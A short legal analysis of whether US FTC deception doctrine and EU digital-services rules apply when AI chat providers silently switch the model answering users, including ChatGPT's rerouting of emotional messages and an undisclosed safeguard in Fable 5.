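Consumer-protection law starts from what a company told its customers, so it applies most naturally to the product. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. The commission presumes that express claims matter. No ruling appears to have applied this test yet to a chat product that switched models without telling users.

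Resellers that advertised GPT-5 and delivered a small open model would be the easiest case. ChatGPT's switching of emotional messages to a different model in September 2025 is less clear. The name "GPT-4o" in a paid menu is arguably an express claim about which model will answer. OpenAI could reply that it had announced the switches, but its announcement gave only acute distress as an example, so this defense is weaker for ordinary emotional messages.

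Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, but only inside a very long system card, which may not be prominent enough. The commission generally doesn't accept that fine print can correct a misleading impression. However, the affected customers were mostly engineers working on frontier models, so this is a less typical consumer case.

Under EU law, a company that changes a digital service during a consumer's contract, beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised, must have a valid reason stated in the contract, charge nothing extra and inform the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse, the consumer must get advance notice and can usually end the contract free of charge within 30 days. This rule could well cover retiring a model that subscribers pay to use, but it's less certain that it covers switching models for a single message.

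A customer who complained would also have to show that the switch happened. The Codex user who found GPT-5.2 in the program's logs had those logs as evidence, but someone who only noticed a change of tone in ChatGPT would probably need OpenAI's records.
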